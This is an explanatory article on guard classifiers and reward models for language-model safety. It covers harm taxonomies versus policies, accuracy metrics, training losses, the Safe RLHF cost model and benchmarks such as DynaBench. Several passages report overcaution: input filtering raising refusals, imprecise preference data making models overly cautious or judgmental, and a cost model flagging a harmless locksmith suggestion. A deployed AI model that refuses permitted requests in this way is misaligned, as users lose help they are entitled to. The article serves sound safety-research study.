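# Guard models and reward models for LLM safety: how well each carries over to new harm taxonomies and policies

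## Guard models, reward models and safety policies

Developers of large language models use two kinds of auxiliary model to keep harmful text away from users. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. A reward model scores or ranks candidate responses, and the developer uses those scores to train the language model. Both depend on a definition of harm. Definitions differ between companies and countries, and a company will revise its own when it launches a new product or meets a new kind of misuse. A guard or reward model built around one definition may then have to work under another, and its labels or scores may no longer be correct.

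### Where each model sits

A guard works beside a deployed language model. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines its task. The guard receives a set of safety categories S and an item x, which is either a user's prompt alone or a prompt with the language model's response. It returns a verdict (safe or unsafe) and a category from S, with "not applicable" in place of a category if the verdict is safe. If the guard labels a prompt unsafe, the system blocks it and sends an automatic refusal. If the guard labels a response unsafe, the system rejects it and has the language model write another, which the guard also checks.

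Prompts and responses need separate checks because harm can enter at either point. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard of this type, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is harmless, but the answer falls under criminal planning. An operator can filter inputs, outputs or both. According to Meta's description of a later version, Llama Guard 4, reproduced in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, input filtering stops unsafe content before the language model responds. Output filtering gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely, which reduces needless refusals. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

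*Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes guards, which moderate a language model's inputs and outputs without changing the model, from methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which change its weights. Those methods can reduce the model's reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the safety alignment tax. This is one reason to leave part of the safety work to a guard.

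The reward model does its work earlier, inside training, and users never meet it. In proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that Li and colleagues summarize, the language model writes a response and the reward model gives it a score. A further network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The algorithm combines the two into an "advantage", roughly the amount by which the response beat expectations, and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely in future. It also limits the size of each update, so that one batch of scores cannot pull the language model too far. (Reinforcement-learning papers call the language model under training "the policy". That usage has nothing to do with a safety policy in the sense of written rules.)

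Mistakes are easier to correct in a guard model than in a reward model. An operator who disagrees with a guard's decisions can replace the guard or change its threshold, the score above which it treats content as unsafe, without changing the language model. A reward model's definition of harm passes into the weights of the language model it helps train, so correcting it there generally requires another round of training.

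### Taxonomy and policy

A taxonomy is a list of harm categories, while a policy is the set of written rules, including conditions and exceptions, that determines what counts as a violation. Inan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a taxonomy of risks, which supplies the classes for a classifier, and "risk guidelines", which draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable content within each class. A taxonomy that defines its categories is already a simple policy, but one that only names them leaves open most decisions about what counts as a violation.

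MLCommons and Meta both have a safety category called "Specialized Advice", but they define it differently. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. In that benchmark, a response may give financial, medical, legal or electoral advice only if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Annotators do not check whether the advice is true. Meta based the categories of Llama Guard 4 on the MLCommons taxonomy and kept the name, but the definition in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prohibits content "that contains specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", with no exception for disclaimers.

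The MLCommons and Meta policies differ further on elections. MLCommons places electoral matters under Specialized Advice, where the disclaimer rule applies, while Meta has a separate category for factually incorrect statements about voting. A chatbot that states a polling station's correct opening hours without a disclaimer therefore breaks the MLCommons rule but satisfies Meta's. If it gives the wrong hours with a disclaimer, it satisfies the MLCommons rule but breaks Meta's.

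Some conditions concern what a response leaves out. Under the original Llama Guard guidelines, even a supportive reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is inappropriate unless it links to health resources. AILuminate's self-harm rule has no such requirement and covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse the act. Other conditions depend on context. AILuminate allows a character in a story to encourage a bank robbery but prohibits the assistant from doing so in its own voice.

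Full policies make such conditions explicit. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a guard that takes the operator's policy as part of its input, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. It also advises policy writers to state which rule applies when two conflict and to avoid words such as "usually". One of its sample policies covers teenagers and dangerous dares, including a challenge to take too much of the allergy medicine Benadryl. That policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but forbids it if the user adds "to try the challenge", a distinction that a list of category names could not convey.

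### One sentence under several policies

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of the painkiller paracetamol, and the assistant replies that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours. A pharmacy runs the assistant on its website under a policy that permits dosage advice for over-the-counter medicines. Another company runs the same assistant as a homework helper for children, under a policy that bars medical dosing advice. A guard should label the same reply safe under the pharmacy's policy and unsafe under the homework helper's.

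The published rules also differ on the sentence. If the dose counts as medical advice, the answer violates AILuminate's rule unless it is followed by a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. It violates Meta's wording for Llama Guard 4 with or without that suggestion. Whether the dose counts as medical advice is debatable, because AILuminate separately permits information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on. A figure in grams seems too specific for that exemption, but two careful annotators could disagree.

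In this case, a reward model might compare response A, which states the dose, with response B, which declines and tells the user to ask a parent or a pharmacist. A is better under the pharmacy's policy, because B withholds information the customer is entitled to, but B is better under the homework helper's policy. The reward model has to reverse its ranking even though neither response has changed.

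Real developers face the same situation as the invented children's product. MLCommons classes only two hazards, sexual content and specialized advice, as "contextual", meaning that they are harmless in some applications and unacceptable in others, such as those for children. Developers who apply the standard can switch these two off. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released policies on six risks to teenagers, written as prompts for its guard, and urged developers to adapt them to their own products. The sample policy on dares comes from this set.

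### How researchers measure accuracy

Tests of guards and reward models rest on a few measures. In the table, "flagged" means that the guard labelled an item unsafe.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe | 40 of 50 flagged items are unsafe: 0.80 |
| Recall | Share of unsafe items that the guard flags | The guard flags 40 of 80 unsafe items: 0.50 |
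| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall on the unsafe class | 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Precision averaged over the levels of recall that the guard reaches as the threshold falls | Four items, from highest score to lowest, are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe: (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher | 70 of 100 pairs: 0.70 |

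F1 measures a guard's performance at one threshold, while AUPRC measures how well it ranks all items from most to least likely to be unsafe. Inan and colleagues prefer AUPRC because operators with different needs will choose different thresholds. Calculating it requires a score for each item. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word of its output, and the probability of that word serves as the score. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure content filter did not return probabilities, so Inan and colleagues could not compute AUPRC for them and used precision, recall and F1 instead. A guard that ranks items at random has an AUPRC close to the share of unsafe items in the test set, so the same value can be good on one test set and poor on another. The random baseline for pairwise accuracy is always 0.50.

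All five measures treat the test set's labels as correct, and those labels depend on a policy. The guard in the table flagged 50 items and was right about 40 of them. Suppose the labels followed the homework helper's policy, and 20 of those 40 items were answers about doses that the pharmacy would permit, with the two policies agreeing about everything else. Relabelled for the pharmacy, the test set has 60 unsafe items instead of 80, and the guard has caught 20 of them. Precision falls to 20/50, or 0.40, recall falls to 20/60, or 0.33, and F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.36, although the guard's output hasn't changed. A reward model's score can change even more. One that prefers an answer giving the dose to a refusal in 90 of 100 such pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 under the pharmacy's policy and 0.10 under the homework helper's.

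Guards are also hard to compare with one another because their categories do not match. Evaluations usually reduce all the labels to safe or unsafe, as *UniGuard* (2026) does with rival guards before it compares F1. For tools that score each category separately, Inan and colleagues use the highest category score as the overall score. A tool that gives the paracetamol answer 0.7 for self-harm and 0.1 for every other category thus receives 0.7 overall. If the test set labels the answer unsafe as medical advice, the tool's result counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, even though it flagged the answer for the wrong reason. Two-label scores therefore allow comparison but hide some of the disagreement about what counts as harm. Matching the categories perfectly would not remove the problem, as Inan and colleagues point out, because one policy can be stricter than another within the same category.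 Meta left rival guards out of its published results for Llama Guard 4 because, it said, they typically follow other policies.

### Three kinds of change

"Generalization to a new policy" can refer to three different changes, and they put different demands on a model.

A guard model may encounter new kinds of content under an unchanged policy. For example, a child might ask a homework helper about paracetamol doses in slang, in Portuguese, or inside a story about a nurse. The policy already prohibits dosing advice, but the guard has to recognize the violation in a form it hasn't seen before. More examples labelled under the same policy should help.

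A category can get a new name or code without any change in what it covers. Llama Guard 4 lists Specialized Advice as S6, while another page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists it as S5 with the same wording. The correct verdict is the same in both cases, and a lookup table between the codes would fix the mismatch. A guard that has memorized the codes can still make mistakes, which is why Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers across their training examples.

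A new boundary changes the right verdict on the same text, as when the paracetamol answer moves from the pharmacy to the homework helper. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, lists several ways an operator might change the boundary: activate only part of the default taxonomy, narrow or widen existing rules, or write new ones for a particular domain. The new rules may cover things that no general taxonomy treats as harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Li and colleagues mention academic integrity rules.

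The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "Controversial", for content on which reasonable policies disagree. A strict mode counts such content as unsafe and a loose mode counts it as safe. This helps when one policy is a stricter version of another, but adjusting strictness can't turn the pharmacy's policy into the homework helper's, because each forbids something the other may allow. The homework helper's policy forbids giving the dose but may well allow an essay on the wars of religion, which a pharmacy could reasonably want its assistant to refuse.

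More training data labeled under the old policy does not help with a new boundary either, because the text on which the two policies disagree still has its old labels. The model has to learn the new rule from new labels or from the policy text itself.

When researchers run a guard on another group's benchmark, the writing style, category names and boundary often all differ from those in its training data, so they can't tell from a drop in F1 which difference caused it. A cleaner design holds the content fixed and changes only the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, with a benchmark in which the correct decision for the same image depends on the policy. The main question for both guard models and reward models is how they behave when the boundary moves. New content and new category names matter here mostly because their effects on test results can be mistaken for the effects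 of a moved boundary.

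## What each model learns from its training labels

A guard model learns from single items that annotators have labelled safe or unsafe, while a reward model usually learns from pairs of responses that annotators have ranked. Developers can therefore read a guard model's score on its own, as the probability that an item violates the policy behind the labels, but they can interpret a reward model's score only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt. This difference largely determines what they must do when the definition of unsafe content changes.

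### The guard's objective

Most recent guards are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to write a verdict. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, give the objective for a guard that takes rules as part of its input. For policy text p, content x and correct verdict y, the loss on one training example is

loss = −log P(y | p, x)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this quantity, the cross-entropy, over all examples. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 when it is "safe". A guard that receives no policy has the same objective without p.

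The probability of the verdict word comes from numbers called logits. A language model computes one for every word it could write next, and a larger logit means a higher probability. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", and we ignore all other words, then

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = σ(u − s)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logits of 3.2 and 1.0 give σ(2.2), or 0.90. Equal logits give 0.50.

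For any given input, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of "unsafe" equals the share of such inputs that annotators labelled unsafe. Suppose the paracetamol answer appears 100 times in the training data, 50 times with the pharmacy's label (safe) and 50 times with the homework helper's (unsafe). If a guard receives only the answer, its best prediction is 0.5, and its average loss on these examples can't fall below 0.69 however much data the developer adds. If the input also includes the policy, the guard can distinguish the two cases and the loss can approach zero.

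A guard model may ignore the policy in its input. If every training label follows one policy, the policy text is the same in every example and does not help the guard predict the correct label. The guard can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without using the text, in which case its definition of harm is stored in its weights.

When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they deleted the violated categories from the guidelines in some examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the correct verdict depended on which categories the guidelines listed. This teaches a guard to ignore a category that the guidelines omit. It gives the guard no practice in applying a changed definition, because the description of each category stayed the same throughout training.

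For a third of their examples, Hoover and colleagues also supplied written reasoning, t, before the verdict. The loss for these examples becomes −log P(t, y | p, x), which equals −log P(t | p, x) − log P(y | p, x, t), so the guard learns to produce both the reasoning and the verdict. The probability of the verdict word now depends on the reasoning the guard happened to write, so getting a probability for the content itself would require averaging over many samples of reasoning.

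When a guard writes only a verdict, all its supervision comes from one word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that this encourages shortcuts, since any feature that separates the two labels in the training data will lower the loss. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard's verdict. Their own guard hides words in the text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and its sigmoid is the probability of "unsafe" if both labels are equally common. This method spreads the supervision over the whole text, but the labels and the definition of harm still come from two existing safety datasets.

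### The reward model's objective

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the score. If annotators preferred a, the loss on that pair is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). A lead of 2.5 points for the preferred response gives a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

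It follows that the loss cannot determine the general level of the scores for a prompt. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to x,

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The loss on each pair depends only on this difference, so both models have the same loss on every pair, even if c(x) differs for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, add that pairwise accuracy and the choice of the best response to a prompt also stay the same.

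The cancellation can be useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a way to train a language model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model, and the method works because a term that is expensive to compute depends only on the prompt and so drops out of the difference. For safety decisions about single responses, it causes trouble. Consider a reward model that gives these scores:

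| | Safe response | Unsafe response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Prompt 2 | −1.0 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

The safe response scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Suppose an operator wants to block every response that scores below a single threshold. The threshold must be no higher than −1.0 to let both safe responses through, but higher than −0.4 to block both unsafe ones. No threshold does both, and the best one gets three of the four responses right. If we add 3.1 to both scores for prompt 2, they become 2.1 and −0.4, and any threshold between those values separates safe from unsafe. The training loss is the same before and after this change, so the objective does not favour the version that an operator could use.

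Published reward models give much higher scores overall to the responses for some prompts than for others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six of them on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers also set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, an earlier set. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

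These results concern helpfulness, and the two sets contain responses from different sources, so better responses may account for part of the increase. Three of the six models also learned from absolute ratings, so the pairwise loss can't be the only cause. The offsets evidently contained some information about how good the responses to a prompt were, even though a pairwise loss does not require this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, the mean rating of the responses it selected fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An operator who wants to use reward scores as a safety gate would still have to recalibrate them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

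### What a preference label mixes together

Even when two responses answer the same prompt, the one with the higher score is not necessarily safer. Annotators choosing the better response weigh safety against helpfulness, tone and how a response refuses, and the label records only which response they chose, not why.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, which makes it safer. The other is fuller and better organized, which makes it more helpful. An annotator who can give only one preference has to decide which quality matters more. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference, annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they asked about each quality separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness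 and 66.53% for safety. Annotators still disagreed about a third of the time, so separate questions remove only part of the ambiguity.

Annotators also apply preferences that are not in any policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators, when ranking responses to users at risk of self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues found that preference data collected without precise instructions can also make a language model overly cautious or judgmental.

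A developer can't recover the safety definition from the scores, because different combinations of qualities can produce the same score. As a simplified example, suppose a score is the sum of a safety part, a helpfulness part and a tone part, and a polite refusal scores 2.0 points higher than a harmful answer. The refusal could be 4.0 points better on safety and 2.0 worse on helpfulness, or 0.5 better on safety and 1.5 better on tone. Both combinations give the same loss on this pair. Pairs that vary one quality at a time would help separate the parts, but a typical pair differs in several. Two refusals can both be entirely safe and still receive very different scores because one lectures the user.

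The paracetamol example has the same problem. If annotators preferred the response that declined to give a dose, they may have applied a rule against dosing advice, or they may have liked its kind suggestion to ask a pharmacist. A reward model trained on their choice could favour either feature.

### The Safe RLHF cost model

Ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for that prompt, but absolute labels can. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a term that pulled each prompt's mean score towards its mean human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (0.761 against 0.753), but the responses it selected across prompts had a mean rating 0.118 points lower.

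Safe RLHF, a training method from Peking University, had already used absolute labels for safety. Dai and colleagues train two models. The first is an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The second, the cost model, scores harm, so a higher score is worse. It learns from two kinds of label. Annotators mark each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories, and they also rank pairs of responses by harmlessness alone. Write C for the cost, w for the more harmful response and l for the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss on a pair is then

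−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) · C(w)) − log σ(s(l) · C(l))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero, on the boundary between harmful and harmless. A harmful response should be rated more harmful than this imaginary one, and a harmless response less harmful.

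With the sign terms, shifting both of a prompt's scores by the same amount changes the loss. If we reverse the signs of the four scores in the earlier table and treat them as costs, prompt 1 has a safe response at −2.1 and an unsafe one at 0.4, and prompt 2 has them at 1.0 and 3.5. The Bradley-Terry term is still 0.08 for each pair. The sign terms add 0.63 for prompt 1 and 1.34 for prompt 2, where the safe response is above zero and should be below it. If we keep the gap at 2.5, the loss is lowest when each pair is at −1.25 and 1.25, where the sign terms add only 0.50 per pair. A threshold of zero then separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones.

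Safe RLHF needs the zero point because it trains the language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, and that limit would be meaningless if costs could shift freely from prompt to prompt. A multiplier on the cost rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The rankings also help, since training reduced harm much less effectively when Dai and colleagues used the logits of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

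On balanced test data from three rounds of training, their cost model ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly and classified 85.83% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The test labels follow the same 14 categories as the training labels, so these figures don't measure how the model would perform under another policy. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses the same design with another dataset. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, also keeps the design but adds a weight k that controls how much the sign terms count.

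Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings can outweigh the safety labels. When both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking term still raises the cost of the less safe one. A set of k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, and in their worked example five responses are enough to give a safe response a positive cost.

That calculation counts each label once. In Dai and colleagues' loss, the sign terms appear in every pair, so a response's label counts once for each comparison the response appears in. With this weighting, the safe response in the example has a cost of −0.45, which is correctly negative. The objection would apply if the sign terms had much less weight. In this example, the cost becomes positive when their weight is below about 0.58.

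Pandit and colleagues report more worrying results for the cost model on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. On responses from a language model trained with Safe RLHF, the original cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, against 0.89 for human judges. In a separate example, it classified as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues developed a competing method, and the 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the cost model's 85.83% accuracy on the original data. Differences in the text or in how they applied the model could explain the gap. If the result holds up, a zero point learned on one collection of responses can be badly wrong on another, even when the policy stays the same.

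Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with what is in effect a guard, a classifier trained by cross-entropy on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. Human judges gave the resulting language model a 59% win rate on harmlessness against one trained with Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues also changed the language model's training objective, so this result does not overturn the earlier finding about classifier logits.

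The cost model ranks responses, as a reward model does, and separates safe responses from unsafe ones, as a guard does. Its boundary between safe and unsafe is specific to the 14 categories. An operator can be stricter by lowering the maximum cost allowed, but changing that maximum can't reorder two responses that a new policy ranks the other way.

### Where the safety definition is stored

A safety definition can be stored in a model's weights, its input text, or rules the developer keeps separately. Where it is stored determines what the developer must redo when the definition changes.

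| Design | Where the definition is | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-taxonomy guard | Mainly in the weights | New labels where the policies differ, then retraining of the guard |
| Policy-conditioned guard | In the policy text, which the weights must be able to apply | A new text and a test of whether the guard follows it |
| Reward model trained on preferences | In the weights, mixed with helpfulness and tone | New rankings, then retraining of the reward model and the language model |
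| Safe RLHF cost model | In the weights, with a boundary at zero | New safety labels and rankings, then retraining of the cost model and the language model |
| Rules outside the reward model | In written rules and the prompts of the model that checks them | New rules, a check of the grading, then retraining of the language model |

Principle-following reward models take their criteria as input, just as policy-conditioned guards take a policy. Rule-Based Rewards (Mu et al.) is an example of the design in the last row.

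The amount of relabelling also depends on what the old labels recorded. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant becomes the children's homework helper. If the guard's training data has a category for medical advice, the developer can find the dosing answers there, relabel them as unsafe and leave most of the rest unchanged. The cost model's safety labels would need the same correction, and annotators would also have to re-rank the pairs in which one response gives a dose. An ordinary reward model's training data records only which response each annotator preferred, not which choices depended on the dosing rule, so annotators would have to review every pair in which the rule might have mattered.

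## How guards trained on one taxonomy perform on another

A fixed-taxonomy guard is reliable under a new taxonomy only where the new definition of harm agrees with the one it learned in training. In published tests, these guards show anything from a small loss of accuracy to almost complete failure, depending on how the taxonomies differ and what the test counts as an error.

### How two taxonomies fail to match

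The table shows six ways categories can fail to match. Most of the examples come from *Shieldstral*, in which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a small guard using one taxonomy for part of its training data and designed another for testing it. The example of a widened category comes from the gaming platform Roblox.

| Mismatch | Example | Effect on a guard trained on the old taxonomy |
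|---|---|---|
| Renamed | "Indiscriminate Weapons" becomes "WMDs" | Verdict still correct if the scope is the same; the name needs a lookup table |
| Split | One group for all crime becomes property crime, cybercrime and drug crime | Verdict still correct if every part stays prohibited, but a broad old label doesn't show which part applies |
| Merged | Fifteen hate-related categories become four | Verdict still correct if the total scope is the same; several old labels count as one new label |
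| Narrowed | "Suicide & Self-Harm" becomes "Suicide Promotion" | The guard flags content that is now permitted, so precision falls |
| Widened | "Sexual Content" becomes "Romantic and Sexual Content" | The guard misses content that is now prohibited, so recall falls |
| Missing | "Trade Secrets" exists only in the new taxonomy | The guard misses these violations unless they resemble a harm it knows |

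The new taxonomy may also drop a category that the guard has learned. The guard then keeps flagging that content, and its precision falls.

Real taxonomies usually combine several of these mismatches. In *Shieldstral*, the training taxonomy divides sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test taxonomy divides it by consent. An item labeled "Sexual Explicit" in the training taxonomy could belong under pornography or sexual assault in the test taxonomy, and someone has to reread it to decide. Ten of the test taxonomy's 12 top-level groups have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, but none of its 52 lowest-level categories exactly matches any of the training taxonomy's 73.

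Researchers who combine safety datasets face the same difficulty. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes an effort to merge nine datasets under 15 shared categories. Translating the old labels directly introduced mismatches and noise, so the researchers relabelled everything. Three language models judged each item independently, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 items. Human experts then adjudicated. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), Nandwana, Lim and colleagues at Roblox instead kept each dataset's own labels and trained their guard on every category as a separate task.

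### What a safe/unsafe score hides

Renamed, split and merged categories cause few problems when evaluators reduce all labels to safe or unsafe. A category missing from the guard's training taxonomy is harder to notice, because the guard can score well overall while failing completely on that category.

In the original Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on their own test prompts. Its AUPRC was 0.764 for separating safe from unsafe prompts, but only 0.035 for prompts about guns and illegal weapons and 0.085 for prompts about controlled substances. Both category scores are close to chance, even though Inan and colleagues compared each category with safe prompts only, which makes the task easier. Their full dataset has 166 gun prompts and 7,228 safe ones, so a random ranking would score about 0.02 for guns, and it would score about 0.07 for controlled substances.

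OpenAI's service had no category for weapons or drugs at the time. These two categories made up only 11% of the unsafe prompts in the dataset, so missing them had little effect on the overall figure of 0.764. That figure would have been of almost no use to an operator who mainly wanted to stop illegal gun sales.

Scores based only on safe and unsafe labels also hide differences in strictness between datasets. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 91.4% on prompts from Aegis, a safety dataset, in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode scored higher, at 81.3% compared with 68.8% for strict mode. Only the mode changed within each dataset, so the datasets' creators must have drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

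This guard's headline average of 90.0% on English prompts is calculated from the higher-scoring mode on each benchmark. An operator with a new policy would need their own labelled examples to know which mode scores higher.

The two modes differed much less on responses, by at most 6.3 points on any English benchmark. The Qwen team suggests that dataset creators disagree more about prompts because some allow borderline prompts, expecting the language model to answer them safely, while others prefer to block them at the start.

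A test can avoid these problems by covering only one category per question. In the *Shieldstral* test, a guard might have to decide whether a passage about kidnapping describes deliberate physical harm. The correct answer is no, because kidnapping has its own category. A guard that has only learned to recognize harmful text in general will get this wrong, although it would get full credit if the only labels were safe and unsafe.

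### Llama Guard's adaptation tests

Inan and colleagues were among the first to test whether a guard could apply a new taxonomy given in its prompt. They used OpenAI's moderation set of 1,680 prompts, which are labelled under OpenAI's categories.

| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with category descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
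| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

With descriptions and examples, Llama Guard outscored the service that OpenAI had built for this taxonomy. This was encouraging in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how well the guard adapts, because Llama Guard already scored 0.837 without adaptation. Both taxonomies cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and this overlap probably accounts for most of the score. Adding the new categories raised the score by only 0.010, and the descriptions and examples added another 0.025. However, the examples may have helped by showing typical items as well as where the boundary lay. Inan and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs.

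Llama Guard did worse when it also had to identify the right category. Unlike OpenAI's taxonomy, Llama Guard's doesn't distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. It also has no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence, or sexual content involving minors. Examples in the prompt reduced the resulting errors here too.

Inan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 items from real conversations with chatbots, labelled for toxicity. Before this, with only a description of ToxicChat's taxonomy in its prompt, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626. They fine-tuned it on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data, and did the same with Llama2-7b, the language model they had built it from. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama2-7b trained on all of it.

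Training on one taxonomy can therefore greatly reduce the data a guard needs to learn a second. Llama Guard had presumably learned features of harmful text that both taxonomies use, as well as how to give a verdict in the required format. Llama2-7b produced only malformed output before fine-tuning. But the operator still has to label a fifth of the data under the new definition, and ToxicChat's definition of toxicity is close to the harms Llama Guard was already trained to detect.

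### DynaBench

DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues released in 2025, uses rules much further from the usual harm categories. Each item contains a policy and a dialogue between a user and a company's AI agent. The guard has to detect whether the agent broke any of the policy's rules.

DynaBench's test set has 543 handcrafted dialogues. For each one, the writers chose one of 12 kinds of business impact and one of 16 "failure modes", or ways a guard might go wrong. They then created a policy and described by hand how the agent would break or comply with it, and language models helped turn these descriptions into dialogues. The policies have between 1 and 91 rules, with a median of 10. No rule appears in both the training and test sets, so a guard trained on DynaBench can't succeed by memorizing the test rules.

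One policy forbids a gym's agent from revealing when members have appointments. A user asks for training slots before noon if a certain member has a session on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The agent offers 9 and 10 a.m., which reveals that the member has a session that day. Without that rule, a guard would have no basis for flagging the dialogue.

Hoover and colleagues labelled the test set by hand. Several annotators then reviewed a sample of 25 dialogues, agreeing with one another on all of them and with the existing label on 96%. For the much larger training set, GPT-4o checked each dialogue against one rule at a time, and a dialogue failed if it broke any rule. The guard under test must check all the rules together, which is harder.

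Cases for two of the failure modes test whether a guard follows a policy that moves the boundary on a familiar safety topic. In "ultra safety" cases, the policy widens a harm category to prohibit language that ordinary taxonomies would allow, such as mildly inflammatory remarks. In "anti safety" cases, it narrows a category by explicitly permitting something a guard might otherwise flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. In the paracetamol example, the homework helper would fit the first type and the pharmacy the second.

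The table compares each guard's average F1 on six safety benchmarks with its F1 on DynaBench, both in per cent. The last column gives the standard deviation across six DynaBench runs.

| Guard | Safety benchmarks | DynaBench | Standard deviation on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| NemoGuard | 72.3 | 23.7 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
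| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B without reasoning | 75.1 | 51.1 | Not reported |

(The published safety averages differ by up to about 2.5 points from the means of the six individual scores, which is too little to affect the comparison.)

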